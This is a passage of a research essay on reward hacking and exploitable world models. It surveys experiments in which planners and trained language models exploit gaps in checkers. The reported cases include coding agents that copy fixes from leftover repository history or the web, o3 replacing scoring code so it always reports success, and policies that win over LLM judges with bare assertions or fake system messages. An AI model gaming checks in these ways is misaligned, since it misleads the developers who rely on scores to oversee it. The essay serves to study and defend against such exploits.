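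At each step, the planner samples many sequences of pushes and uses the model to predict where each would take the cart. It carries out the first push of the best sequence, observes the cart's actual position, and plans again. The planner drove left and never touched the wall when it used the correct model, but with the flawed model it drove right and hit the wall in every episode, wherever the wall stood. The table compares these results with those from random driving, which served as the test.

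| Wall position | Random runs that hit the wall | Chance that 40 runs miss it | Flawed planner's episodes that hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.7% | under 0.1% | 100% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 100% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 100% |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 91% | 100% |

With the wall at position 8, the planner earned an average of 0.02 per episode using the flawed model, against 17.77 using the correct one. Replanning at every step didn't free the cart. When the cart is stopped at the wall, the model predicts that the next push will carry it through, so the planner pushes again. The failed pushes don't change the model, so the planner keeps pushing until the episode ends. Aguilar Martín found the same behaviour in a pendulum with a hard stop and in an object that moves on a plane with two sticky patches.

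Language models then wrote the programs from instructions that didn't mention the wall. With the wall at position 8, half of 40 samples of random driving contained no collision. In all 20 of those cases, the program had no wall but still passed the test, and the planner got stuck. The same samples were used to write and test the programs, which made the test weaker than it looked. Across the study, 650 programs matched their own samples perfectly, but 40 of them failed on a fresh sample of the same size.

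Finding an error doesn't always lead to a fix. For the wall and the pendulum stop, the GPT models wrote the exact missing rule in 105 of the 111 attempts where the sample contained a collision. For the patches on the plane, neither the GPT models nor a third model wrote the exact rule in any of 156 attempts. In the chess-like game, twelve programs still lacked the piece-counting rule after the language models were shown exactly which results were wrong.

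### Which errors can hide from a test

Not every flaw in the cart's model was dangerous. When Aguilar Martín doubled the drag in the model, random driving exposed the mistake every time. A 3 per cent error in the drag usually passed the test, but it did not make the planner's plans worse. A large error can escape a random test only if it affects a small part of the possible situations, which is difficult when both the real motion and the model's prediction change smoothly. If neither changes faster than a rate *L* as the situation changes, a model that is wrong by η in one situation must be wrong by more than a tolerance ε in every situation within a distance of (η − ε)/(2*L*). A large error can stay confined to a tiny region only if something changes abruptly, as it does at a wall, under a rule that suddenly takes effect, or when a person vanishes from the model on crouching.

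Aguilar Martín also calculated where a clean test could rule out an error as large as the wall's, provided the models were smooth enough. Only 1.9 per cent of the stuck planner's queries fell in that region, so the test's assurance applied mostly to situations the planner didn't query.

The type of planner made a large difference. A second planner used the cross-entropy method, which samples plans, keeps the best and samples again near them. It lost almost nothing with the same wall-less model, because its sampled plans seldom went past the wall and so rarely reached the false reward. Such a search can also miss real rewards. Another version of the original planner marked the places where a prediction had failed and avoided plans that crossed them. One collision was enough to stop the exploitation on the track and the pendulum. The method worked less well on the plane, where it failed in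 7 of 20 episodes at the hardest setting.

### When a world model is exploitable

These experiments use errors that the experimenter chose. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether any imperfect model can avoid the problem. Let V(π, T) be the total reward that policy π can expect if the world behaves as model T predicts, with later rewards counting for less. Two models T and T′ are exploitable, relative to a set of policies and a task, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

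V(π, T) > V(π′, T) and V(π′, T′) > V(π, T′)

If T is the real world and T′ is the planner's model, π is better in the real world but π′ scores higher in the model. In the warehouse example, π is the detour and π′ is the route down the aisle.

The definition copies one for reward hacking by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They keep the world fixed and compare two reward functions, R and R′, which are hackable if

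V(π, R) > V(π′, R) and V(π′, R′) > V(π, R′)

Both definitions involve ranking two policies in the wrong order. In Skalse and colleagues' definition, the ranking is wrong because of a mistake about what is worth achieving, while in the definition for world models the mistake is about what actions will cause.

The main theorem covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, in which every state is reachable. It assumes that the set of policies contains at least one policy along with all slight variations of it, including small changes to its action probabilities. It also assumes that the policies don't all have the same value under either model, and that their ranking differs between the two models. Under these assumptions, the two models are always exploitable.

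The proof is based on small changes to a policy. If the two models' directions of steepest improvement differ anywhere in the rich part of the set, some small change raises expected reward under one model and lowers it under the other. The policies before and after that change are the required pair. If the directions agree throughout that part, the mathematical form of the value function forces the two models to rank all policies identically, a case the theorem excludes.

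The result is narrower than its title suggests. The theorem assumes that the two models rank policies differently, and concludes that they must rank at least one pair in strictly opposite order. The rankings can't differ only in ties, where one model rates two policies equally and the other rates one higher.

Such a pair can exist without any planner acting on it. Suppose three policies are really worth 10, 5.01 and 5, and the model assigns them values of 10, 5 and 5.01. The model is exploitable by the definition, but a planner that picks the top policy still chooses correctly. The theorem also covers sets that contain only nearly optimal policies, so discarding the bad ones doesn't remove every wrong ranking. But if the real values of the remaining policies are all within a small amount of the best, choosing the wrong one loses at most that much value. Harm requires a policy that the model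 greatly overrates and a search that finds it. The theorem doesn't guarantee either condition, but both occur in the cart experiment.

Limiting the planner to a short list of policies does not guarantee that a safe imperfect world model exists. For reward functions, Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite list nearly always allows a proxy that differs from the true reward without reversing the order of any two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a counterexample to the corresponding claim for world models. No exploitation occurs in the counterexample itself, because all models rank its three policies identically. It is still an open question which conditions a short list must meet to guarantee a safe imperfect model.

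### How far ahead it is safe to plan

A more useful guarantee ignores small reversals. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and each prefers its own favourite by more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest difference between the two models' predictions for any state and action, measured as the greatest gap in the probability they give to any outcome. If a reward *t* steps ahead counts γᵗ as much as one now, the effective planning horizon is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9. No policies are ε-exploitable as long as this horizon is at most

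H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. With δ = 0.0001 it is 101, so a model a hundred times as accurate allows planning only about nine times as far ahead. A simpler and stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ). Within the safe horizon, the two models' values for any policy differ by at most ε, so the plan that looks best in the model is at most 2ε worse than the best real plan, however hard the planner searches.

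However, δ is a maximum over all situations. If the cart's track had finitely many positions, the flawed model would be certain that the cart moves on where it actually always stops. δ would then be 1 even if the model were perfect everywhere else, and with ε = 1 the safe horizon would shrink from 11 steps to 2. The guarantee is therefore useful for models that are slightly wrong everywhere, but it allows almost no planning with a model that is completely wrong in rare situations. Random testing can't establish that δ is small because it doesn't examine the worst case.

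Short horizons can still help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) describes a planner for learned world models that considers only five candidate plans, improves each one slightly, carries out the first action of the best and plans again. Spieler and Behnke checked for exploitation on one task, swinging a two-jointed pendulum upright, by comparing predicted rewards with actual ones. The differences were small over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They think this is probably because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step, but they didn't test either explanation separately. In other experiments, looking further ahead sometimes made performance worse, and they suggest that errors in the model may be the cause.

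The planner had other advantages. Its candidates stayed close to a policy that had trained alongside the model, so it rarely queried the model about unfamiliar situations. During training, the model kept learning from the results of the planner's actions. If an error in the model led the planner to choose an action, the result would have provided the data needed to correct that error, whereas a fixed checker isn't updated.

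The cart planner also replanned at every step, but it stayed stuck. Replanning corrects errors that build up over a long plan, because each new plan starts from the real position. It doesn't help when the model makes the same wrong prediction about the next step every time.

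## Why the same gap is used again on other tasks

The cart hit the same wall in every episode because it faced the same situation each time with the same flawed model. The third premise is the stronger claim that a gap a planner finds on one task is used again on others. This can happen in three ways. A search can store a plan that passed and submit it again. Training can make a rewarded output more probable. Since a model answers every prompt with the same parameters, an update from one task can also change its outputs on all the others.

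### Plans that a search stores

Suppose the warehouse planner tries 100 routes for each crate, and one route in 10,000 falls into the gap. For about 1 per cent of crates, or ten in a thousand, it finds a bad route that passes. Now suppose the planner saves the fastest route that has ever passed and submits it first for the next crate. If the bad route is the fastest, the planner needs to find it only once, which takes about 100 crates on average. The remaining 900 or so crates all take the bad route.

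Saving the route is useful only because the checker repeats its error. But a saved route works only for crates with the same start and destination on the same floor map, so a warehouse with different aisles would require finding a new one. A general habit of cutting through aisles during restocking would work in every building, and training can produce such habits.

### Outputs that training makes more probable

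In reinforcement learning, each reward makes an output more probable, so the policy produces it more often and it earns more rewards. This loop can start only if the policy sometimes produces the output and the checker sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the rate at which the policy produces a kind of answer (its propensity, *p*) by the rate at which the checker wrongly accepts it (its false-positive rate, *f*), and call the product exposure. In their runs the policy generates 256 answers per training step, so that kind of answer initially earns an average of 256 × *p* × *f* rewards per step.

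They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems, with another language model as the judge and only source of reward. They studied 14 kinds of answer that contain no mathematics, such as stray symbols, bare assertions that the answer is correct, fake system messages, and an opening phrase with no reasoning after it. Before training, they measured how often each judge accepted an example of each kind on 471 problems, and how often each kind appeared in 4,000 of the policy's answers.

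The policy almost never wrote such answers unprompted, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on a mixture of its own correct answers and the empty ones. They made three starting policies and rotated the shares between them, so that each kind of empty answer made up 0.3 per cent of the mixture for one policy, 1.2 per cent for another and 4 per cent for the third. This changed how likely each policy was to write a given kind, while the judge's false-positive rate for that kind stayed the same.

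Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. Lyu and colleagues counted a run as exploited when the share of test answers that were wrong, accepted and of one kind rose by at least 5 percentage points at two evaluations in a row. In all 12 runs, the first kind to be exploited had the highest exposure. The false-positive rate alone identified that kind in 6 runs, and propensity alone in 2. In 5 runs, that kind had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity.

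Six further runs each used only two empty kinds, which together made up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the mixture. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair so that exposure disagreed with either the false-positive rate or propensity. Here are two of those runs, which used the same judge.

| Run | Kind of answer | Propensity | Judge accepts | Exposure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | False claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Took hold at step 60 |
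| A | Bare assertion of correctness | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never took hold |
| B | Bare assertion of correctness | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Took hold at step 60 |
| B | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never took hold |

The bare assertion lost in run A because the policy seldom wrote it, even though the judge nearly always accepted it. It won in run B, where the policy wrote it more often. In all six of these runs, how often the policy used each strategy determined which one won.

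In the main runs, a kind of answer received between 234 and 804 rewards before it became established, so the time to exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. Lyu and colleagues' fitted curve places exploitation near step 138 for an exposure of 2 and near step 67 for an exposure of 4.

The number of rewards also bears on the third premise. With 2,229 training problems, even 804 rewards come to about one for every three problems, far too few for the policy to have learned the trick separately on each. The researchers also measured exploitation on 100 other problems. Rewards from different problems must therefore have reinforced a single habit.

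### Hard prompts and later takeovers

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight tries. An exposure of 1.92 could be enough to produce it there, while even an exposure of 9.4 produced none on easy problems, which the policy had solved five to seven times in eight.

The likely reason is that GRPO compares answers within each group. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers to hard problems, so an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted nearly two thirds of the answers to easy problems, where the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. A kind of empty answer also becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the average answer. A kind that passes 61 per cent of the time spreads quickly where a fifth of all answers pass, but slowly becomes rarer where 64 per cent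 do. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

The same condition lets one loophole replace another. Once answers using the first loophole fill most of a group, the group's average acceptance rate rises towards theirs. Another loophole can then spread only if the judge accepts it even more often and the policy still writes it. A second loophole took hold later in six runs, and each time it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. When Lyu and colleagues repeated run A with a different random seed, the bare assertion took hold 20 steps after the false claim of authority and had replaced it by the end. In run A itself, the policy had stopped writing bare assertions, so the first loophole was not replaced. Exposure at the start therefore predicts which loophole a policy exploits first, but the policy may end up using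 a different one.

In two runs, a fixed rule rejected the kind of exploit that had taken hold before. Another kind took hold instead, only 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

All of this depends on the fine-tuning that planted the empty answers. Without it, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 kinds. Even if a judge had accepted all of them, the policy would have received fewer than 0.03 rewards per step for such answers, or fewer than nine in a 300-step run. At 0.03 per step, collecting even 234 rewards would take 7,800 steps. Three control runs without planted answers showed no exploitation, although they used the most vulnerable judge. The experiments show how a gap spreads once a policy occasionally writes the kind of wrong answer a judge accepts, but not that a small model would reach that point on its own. A larger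 policy might find kinds of answer that nobody had listed.

### If training only filtered the answers

Under one idealized account of training, a gap wouldn't spread between tasks at all. Suppose training maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and that it finds the exact optimum. The optimal policy then gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability

π\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β)

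where π₀ is the starting model, *r* is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Every accepted answer earns the same reward, so training multiplies all of their probabilities by the same factor. If the starting model gives the correct answer 40 per cent of the time and an accepted wrong answer 5 per cent of the time, the ratio is eight to one before training and eight to one afterwards. With a very weak penalty, the probabilities end at about 89 and 11 per cent.

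In this account, training filters out the answers the checker rejects and leaves the proportions among the accepted answers unchanged. The wrong answer becomes more common, rising from 5 to 11 per cent, but each prompt's mix of answers still comes from the starting model and doesn't depend on what happens on other prompts.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use this known result as a baseline and ask why real training departs from it. Real training takes many small steps, often with little or no penalty, and all prompts share the parameters it updates.

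### Sixty-four multiplication problems

Li and colleagues chose a task small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The 64 prompts are multiplications of two digits from 2 to 9, and the possible answers are the 100 two-digit strings from 00 to 99. The policy is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with 101,706 parameters. In the main experiment, the verifier accepts the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer to each prompt, so its false-positive rate is constant. The researchers vary universality, the share of prompts on which the verifier accepts the same wrong answer. Universality ranges from 1/64, when the accepted wrong answer is different for every prompt, to 1, when it is the same for all 64. Egashira and colleagues' trigger words had a universality of 1, because the checker accepted them on every problem.

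Prompts where the verifier rejects a wrong answer matter as much as prompts where it accepts that answer. Suppose half of the model's answers pass, so the average reward is 0.5. On a prompt where the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer, that answer gets a reward of 1, and the update pushes it up by 0.5. On a prompt where the verifier rejects it, the answer gets 0, and the update pushes it down by 0.5. Because all prompts share the same parameters, each push changes the answer's probability on every prompt, not just the one it came from.

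If the answer passes on 48 prompts and fails on 16, the total push is 48 × 0.5 − 16 × 0.5 = +16, and the answer tends to become more common even on prompts where it fails. If it passes on 16 and fails on 48, the total is −16, and it tends to become less common even where it would earn a reward. The balance shifts as the model improves. Once 90 per cent of answers pass, a pass adds only 0.1 and a failure subtracts 0.9. The answer that passes on 48 prompts then has a total of 48 × 0.1 − 16 × 0.9 = −9.6, so training starts to make it less common.

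These calculations assume that the model gives the wrong answer equally often on every prompt and that all prompts influence one another equally. Neither assumption was true of the actual model. Li and colleagues treat the rule as a guide to the direction of one influence among several.

The results mostly followed this pattern. The hack fraction is the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, averaged over prompts, and it was 0.128 before training. After training with a standard optimizer (Adam), it was 0.025 when each wrong answer worked on only one prompt, with a true accuracy of 97.4 per cent. When one wrong answer worked on every prompt, the hack fraction was 0.160 and true accuracy was 84.0 per cent. The 0.160 is an average over ten runs that ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median of 0.11, so this setup doesn't establish that training amplified the wrong answer that worked on every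 prompt. The changes in hack fraction in other setups do show this amplification.

| Training setup | Answer works on one prompt | Answer works on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −0.104 | +0.028 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
| GRPO with groups of eight | −0.103 | +0.663 |

With GRPO, the hack fraction rose above its starting value once about 27 per cent of prompts accepted the same wrong answer.

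The size of each training step affects whether a wrong answer becomes more or less common. At the two highest learning rates for Adam, all ten runs amplified even the wrong answer that worked on a single prompt, and at one of those rates true accuracy in that condition fell to 27.5 per cent. But greater universality led to a higher hack fraction in ten of the eleven combinations of optimizer and learning rate, and training broke down in the eleventh.

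### Separate parameters for each prompt

To check that sharing was the cause, Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own copy of the transformer. The copies started from the same weights and trained for the same number of steps, but each saw only its own prompt. Universality then made almost no difference, with each doubling raising the hack fraction by 0.002, compared with 0.021 in the shared model. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 prompts, the copies' hack fraction still fell by 0.090 and they reached 95.9 per cent accuracy, whereas the shared model lost accuracy to the same gap.

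Where the model makes the mistake also matters. In the main experiment, the starting model had learned to give each wrong answer mostly on the prompts that would accept it, so the prompts that rejected it had less effect on training. Li and colleagues also tried a starting model that gave the same wrong answer about equally often on all prompts. Training then suppressed the answer at every universality below 1, even when half of the prompts accepted it. A wrong answer that works on only some tasks is therefore more likely to survive training if the model mostly limits it to those tasks. A capable planner might well do that, but this model learned its pattern of mistakes from supervised training rather than discovering it.

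A final experiment compared two patches to the verifier. For each prompt, the verifier accepted two wrong answers, one shared by all prompts and one specific to that prompt. One patch made it reject the shared answer, and the other made it reject all the prompt-specific ones. Each patch removed 64 errors, one per prompt, so the two patches would score the same in an audit that counts errors.

After training from the same starting models, accuracy was 98.7 per cent with the common answer removed and 90.9 per cent with the individual ones removed. At three times the learning rate, the difference grew to 38 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 22 to 55. The verifier's score stayed above 97 per cent in every case, so developers watching only that score would have missed the problem.

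Sharing parameters accounts for only part of the difference. Policies with separate parameters also did 6 points better with the common answer removed, because the starting model produced the two kinds of wrong answer at different rates. If the effects add up, sharing contributed about 32 points at the higher learning rate and about 2 points at the lower rate, where its contribution was indistinguishable from zero.

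A shared error in this tiny model is one identical string, but in a language model it would more often be the same kind of mistake. Nobody has yet measured whether rejecting prompts suppress narrow exploits in a large model. The experiment is still a reason to count how many tasks share an error when auditing a checker, as well as how many errors there are.

### One flaw in the task files, hundreds of tasks

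The same gap can appear in hundreds of tests for coding agents, because developers build the tasks by the same recipe. In the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, an agent must fix real bugs from public software projects. To make a task, developers copy a project's files and recorded history, then reset the files to the moment before someone fixed the bug. Hidden tests then check the agent's repair. If the developers forget to delete the later history, the real fix is still among the agent's files.

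*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a model that the AI company Poolside was training with reinforcement learning. Over a weekend, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20 per cent to about 64 per cent, enough for first place on the leaderboard. Its scores on other benchmarks showed no similar jump. The agent had been searching the leftover history for the fix. The team found the same flaw in the files used to build two other benchmarks and a milder form in a third.

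The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, describes the same leftover fixes in the official SWE-Bench files. It also tracks how often Qwen3-32B used certain history-searching commands while training on uncorrected files. That count is only a rough measure of cheating, since some of the commands have ordinary uses.

According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), removing the obvious links to later history wasn't enough. As training went on, the agent learned to reconnect the project to its public GitHub repository or download the history again. On every task, the hidden tests accepted a copied fix as readily as an original one, so deleting the leftover history removed only the nearest source to copy from.

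In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, who works at the coding-tool company Cursor, measured how heavily a finished model relied on copying. Jain used an automated auditor to examine 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. In 63 per cent of the successful runs, the model had retrieved the fix. It found the fix on the public web in 57 per cent of all runs and in the leftover history in 9 per cent. When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. The audit shows that the same weakness worked on hundreds of tasks, but it was an evaluation, so it can't show how the model acquired the behaviour.

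A copied fix is usually correct. It counts as a false positive only if the aim is to reward agents for solving the problem themselves, and a user who just wants working software may not mind the copying. So these cases are better evidence that agents reuse a gap than that the reuse does harm.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, gives examples in which the work itself was worthless. OpenAI's o3 sometimes replaced the scoring code with code that always reported success, or returned an answer that the scorer had already calculated. On one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, o3 eventually cheated in every run. It also cheated on several tasks in one family. But across HCAST, METR's larger and more varied set of tasks, it cheated in only 0.7 per cent of runs. METR suggests that the difference may arise because o3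 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder. The model reused gaps within a task or a family of tasks, but METR didn't find one flaw that worked on every task.

### Habits that outlast the gap

A model can also carry over a broader tendency to cheat from training, beyond any particular trick. In many runs of a METR task involving programming contests, o3 wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. The evaluation gave o3 no reward for its score, so METR takes the cheating as evidence of what the model learned in earlier training.

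In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) closed the gap and checked whether the habit persisted. Gui gave recent coding models 20 difficult tasks from three large software projects, with three runs per task. The project files contained no later history, and the agents had no network access. Nearly every model still searched for the fix at some point. Agents usually tried to solve the task themselves first. When they got stuck, they searched the visible history, then the raw storage beneath it, and sometimes the rest of the disk. These searches were concentrated on the hardest problems and rare on easier ones.

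Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. That would explain why they kept looking where there was nothing to find, but the evidence is a record of the agents' actions, not their training. A model could also have learned from human programmers to look through a project's history when stuck.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that some training environments for using a computer accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. Related reward hacking then appeared in computer-use environments that Anthropic had held out of training, so the behaviour spread to new tasks of the same general type. Anthropic checked every environment of this type and removed the faulty ones from later training runs.

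*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar spread in smaller models. In its training environment, a model could pass by editing the test file. The researchers trained several models there and then tested them on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that allowed different tricks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate on HumanEval rose from 3 per cent before any of this training to 38 per cent after it. Qwen3-8B's rate was still 3 per cent after fine-tuning on examples that included cheating, and reinforcement learning raised it to 17 per cent. Since the tricks differed, the models must have learned something more general than how to edit one file.

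Models differ in how readily they generalize hacking from one task to another. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI, an open research group, describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The group had more trouble than expected getting reinforcement learning to produce any hacking on these problems. It suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one coding problem to another, which fits poorly with the rise that *Countdown-Code* found in Qwen3-8B. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models generalized hacking much more readily in EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments.

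## Whether optimization discovers exploits or selects existing mistakes

EleutherAI had trouble getting some models to hack at all, which fits a broader objection to the argument. Training may only reinforce mistakes that the model already makes and the checker happens to accept, whereas the second and third premises describe a planner that finds gaps and then uses them widely. If training only reinforces existing mistakes, developers could find most of the relevant gaps by sampling the model beforehand.

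### Telling selection from discovery

Optimization selects existing mistakes when the wrong outputs a checker rewards are of kinds the starting model already produces. It discovers exploits when it arrives at kinds of wrong output that the starting model would practically never produce. Because a language model gives almost any string some tiny probability, the boundary between selection and discovery depends on how many samples are drawn from the starting model to check whether it produces a given kind of mistake.

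Feedback can help a search discover exploits that a model would almost never produce by chance. Suppose an exploit has five parts, and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of adding the next part correctly. If the checker only passes or fails the finished output, the model must get all five parts right at once, which happens on average once in ten billion attempts. If the score rises a little with each correct part, a search that keeps its best attempt so far needs about 100 attempts per part, or 500 in all.

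An exploit can become more common during training whether optimization discovered it or selected something the model already did. Rewarding the phrase "Reason step by" ruined Egashira and colleagues' model, but the phrase was already common before training, so optimization selected it rather than discovering it.

A better test is to sample the starting model many times on the same tasks, run the samples through the same checker, and compare the wrong answers that pass with those from the trained model. If the same kinds appear, selection is enough to explain them. If they don't appear even in a large sample, discovery is more likely, but a small sample could miss mistakes the starting model rarely makes.

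### Training on leaky code tests

Zhang ran this comparison in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using tests that people train on. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and a later project, MBPP+, generated about a hundred more for each. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 of the problems for 400 steps of GRPO. The model earned reward for passing the original tests in one arm and the extra tests in the other. Both arms used the same problems, settings and computing budget, with five random seeds each.

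Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the hypothesis and the threshold before collecting the data. The leaky tests would count as harmless on average if they lowered scores on held-out problems by less than 1.5 percentage points. The models trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead, with a 95 per cent upper bound of 0.75 on the gap. Both groups improved on the starting model, so the gap wasn't small because training had failed in both. The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but this led to almost no loss of ability.

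The share of false positives, meaning programs that pass the original tests but fail the extra ones, did not grow either. They made up 14.5 per cent of rewarded answers in the first quarter of training and 15.2 per cent in the last, a difference within the noise. The share could have grown, because in about 12 per cent of the groups where any program passed, every passing program was a false positive, and in those groups GRPO pushed the model only towards false positives.

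Some of these programs failed the extra tests without having a real bug. Zhang audited all 2,821 false positives from the 1.5-billion-parameter model and classed 47.6 per cent as real bugs, with an interval from 36 to 61 per cent. The others had failed because of faulty tests, invalid test inputs, differing conventions or time limits. Under an earlier version of the audit rules, the share of real bugs was 69 per cent. It fell as Zhang found more reasons not to count a failure as a bug.

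The evidence for selection comes mainly from the starting models, before any training. Zhang identified 11 recurring kinds of wrong output, and nine were at least as common among the starting models' false positives as after training. Sixteen samples per problem from the starting models also predicted fairly well which problems would later produce false positives (a rank correlation of 0.80). On the problems classed as prone to false positives from those samples, 45.9 per cent of rewarded answers were false positives, against 2.1 per cent on the rest.

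Two other models, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B, gave similar results. The share of false positives stayed flat in Llama and declined in DeepSeek, and the audits classed 63 and 45 per cent of them as real bugs, though Llama's false positives received less scrutiny. Zhang then trained both models afresh for 800 steps, with three seeds per arm, and the share again did not grow. The DeepSeek result is fairly firm, but the Llama runs were so noisy that a rise of four percentage points would probably have gone undetected.

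Zhang also cites a result with a different type of reward, the scores of a language-model judge. Models trained by self-play against the judge earned inflated scores, and picking the best of several samples reproduced the inflation without any training.

These results are what we would expect if training mostly filters answers, as in the idealized account above. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, the programs were short, and the longer runs reused the same 250 problems. With five seeds, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of half a point. It is good evidence that natural false positives can remain in a reward for hundreds of steps without becoming more common, but it provides little evidence about larger models or longer tasks.

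### AlphaEvolve and forgiving scoring code

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches far more on each problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, describes its results on 67 mathematical problems. The system keeps a population of programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, a fixed piece of code scores the new versions, and the next round builds on the high scorers. Each program is usually itself a search for the best object it can find within a time limit, such as 100 seconds. One call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of attempts, all scored by the same code.

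One of the problems comes from the mathematician Paul Erdős, who asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at equal distances from it. A counterexample would be a polygon in which every vertex has four others equally far away. The first scoring code treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. Tao (2025) recounts in the blog post *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve promptly put many of the points in virtually the same place, so the code counted their distances as equal. Tao, one of the four mathematicians on the project, calls the system "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in their code.

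The mathematicians changed the score by rescaling every polygon to the same overall size and dividing each vertex's error by the square of the shortest side. A shortest side of length 0.001 now multiplies the error by a million, so crowding the points together no longer improves the score. With the new score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex has three others at the same distance from it, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none with four. Perhaps no polygon with four exists, in which case every "solution" the old code accepted had to be false.

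Tao recommends using exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which tracks the range a number could lie in, and scoring by the worst case wherever a measurement is uncertain. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that fits round a corner in a corridor. For this problem, the code counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. If it had checked only the listed positions, a sofa could have passed through a wall while moving from one to the next. AlphaEvolve still came within 0.02 per cent of the best possible area with this strict scoring.

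The exploits weren't all numerical. In a set of logic puzzles, AlphaEvolve's programs could question a weaker language model. Readers of Tao's post noticed that one evolved question with a perfect score opened with a fake system override ordering the model to tell the truth.

These cases support the second premise well, because a search reached a gap that expert mathematicians had left in their own code. They are weaker evidence that optimization discovers exploits. A numerical search seems likely to crowd points together as it reduces the measured error, even if the first programs didn't. But Georgiev and colleagues don't report whether the first programs, written before any feedback, already crowded points together.

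### Lists in place of rules

A training experiment in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing an exploit emerge. In its puzzles, the model reads descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and must write a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". A simple verifier applies the rule to the same trains and checks the labels, so a model can pass by just listing which trains are eastbound. Some answers did this, while others disguised the list as a rule that named particular cars instead of a colour or a load.

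Helff and colleagues use isomorphic perturbation testing to catch both. They rename every train and car, keep the properties the same, and run the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, while a list of the old names fails. An answer that passes before the renaming and fails after it counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the final answer, so it works on closed commercial models.

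The GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, took shortcuts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which according to Helff and colleagues were not, took none. The models differ in many other ways, so that contrast alone is hard to interpret. The pattern within the first group is more informative. Of 498 shortcuts, 458 came from the harder half of the difficulty levels. GPT-5 mini took 0, 32 and 84 shortcuts at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

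Helff and colleagues then trained two copies of one base model, changing only the verifier. With the simple verifier, a difference between the scores before and after renaming the objects appeared midway through training and kept widening. With a verifier that renamed the objects, the difference stayed near zero, so the loophole in the simple verifier caused the shortcuts. Training may have discovered these shortcuts, which appeared late, or it may have amplified a listing habit that began at one answer in ten thousand, since both would produce the same curve. The experiment didn't include the heavy sampling of the base model that could distinguish these explanations, and it covered only one kind of puzzle.

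Something similar happened during training on Gaia2, a benchmark in which an agent carries out errands in a simulated smartphone. Its verifier compares the agent's actions with a reference solution and uses a language model to judge free text. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) report in *Gaia2* that an agent learned to fill its answers with increasingly complicated material, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to pass wrong answers. Adding a check on answer style stopped this. The growing complexity suggests that the agent built the exploit in steps, but the paper gives no figures for how often it occurred and no comparison with the untrained agent.

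Froger and colleagues also tested the verifier on 450 hand-labelled runs, and it agreed with the human label on 98 per cent of them. As with any fixed test, the result doesn't show how many errors an agent might learn to cause.

### Growth without new kinds of mistake

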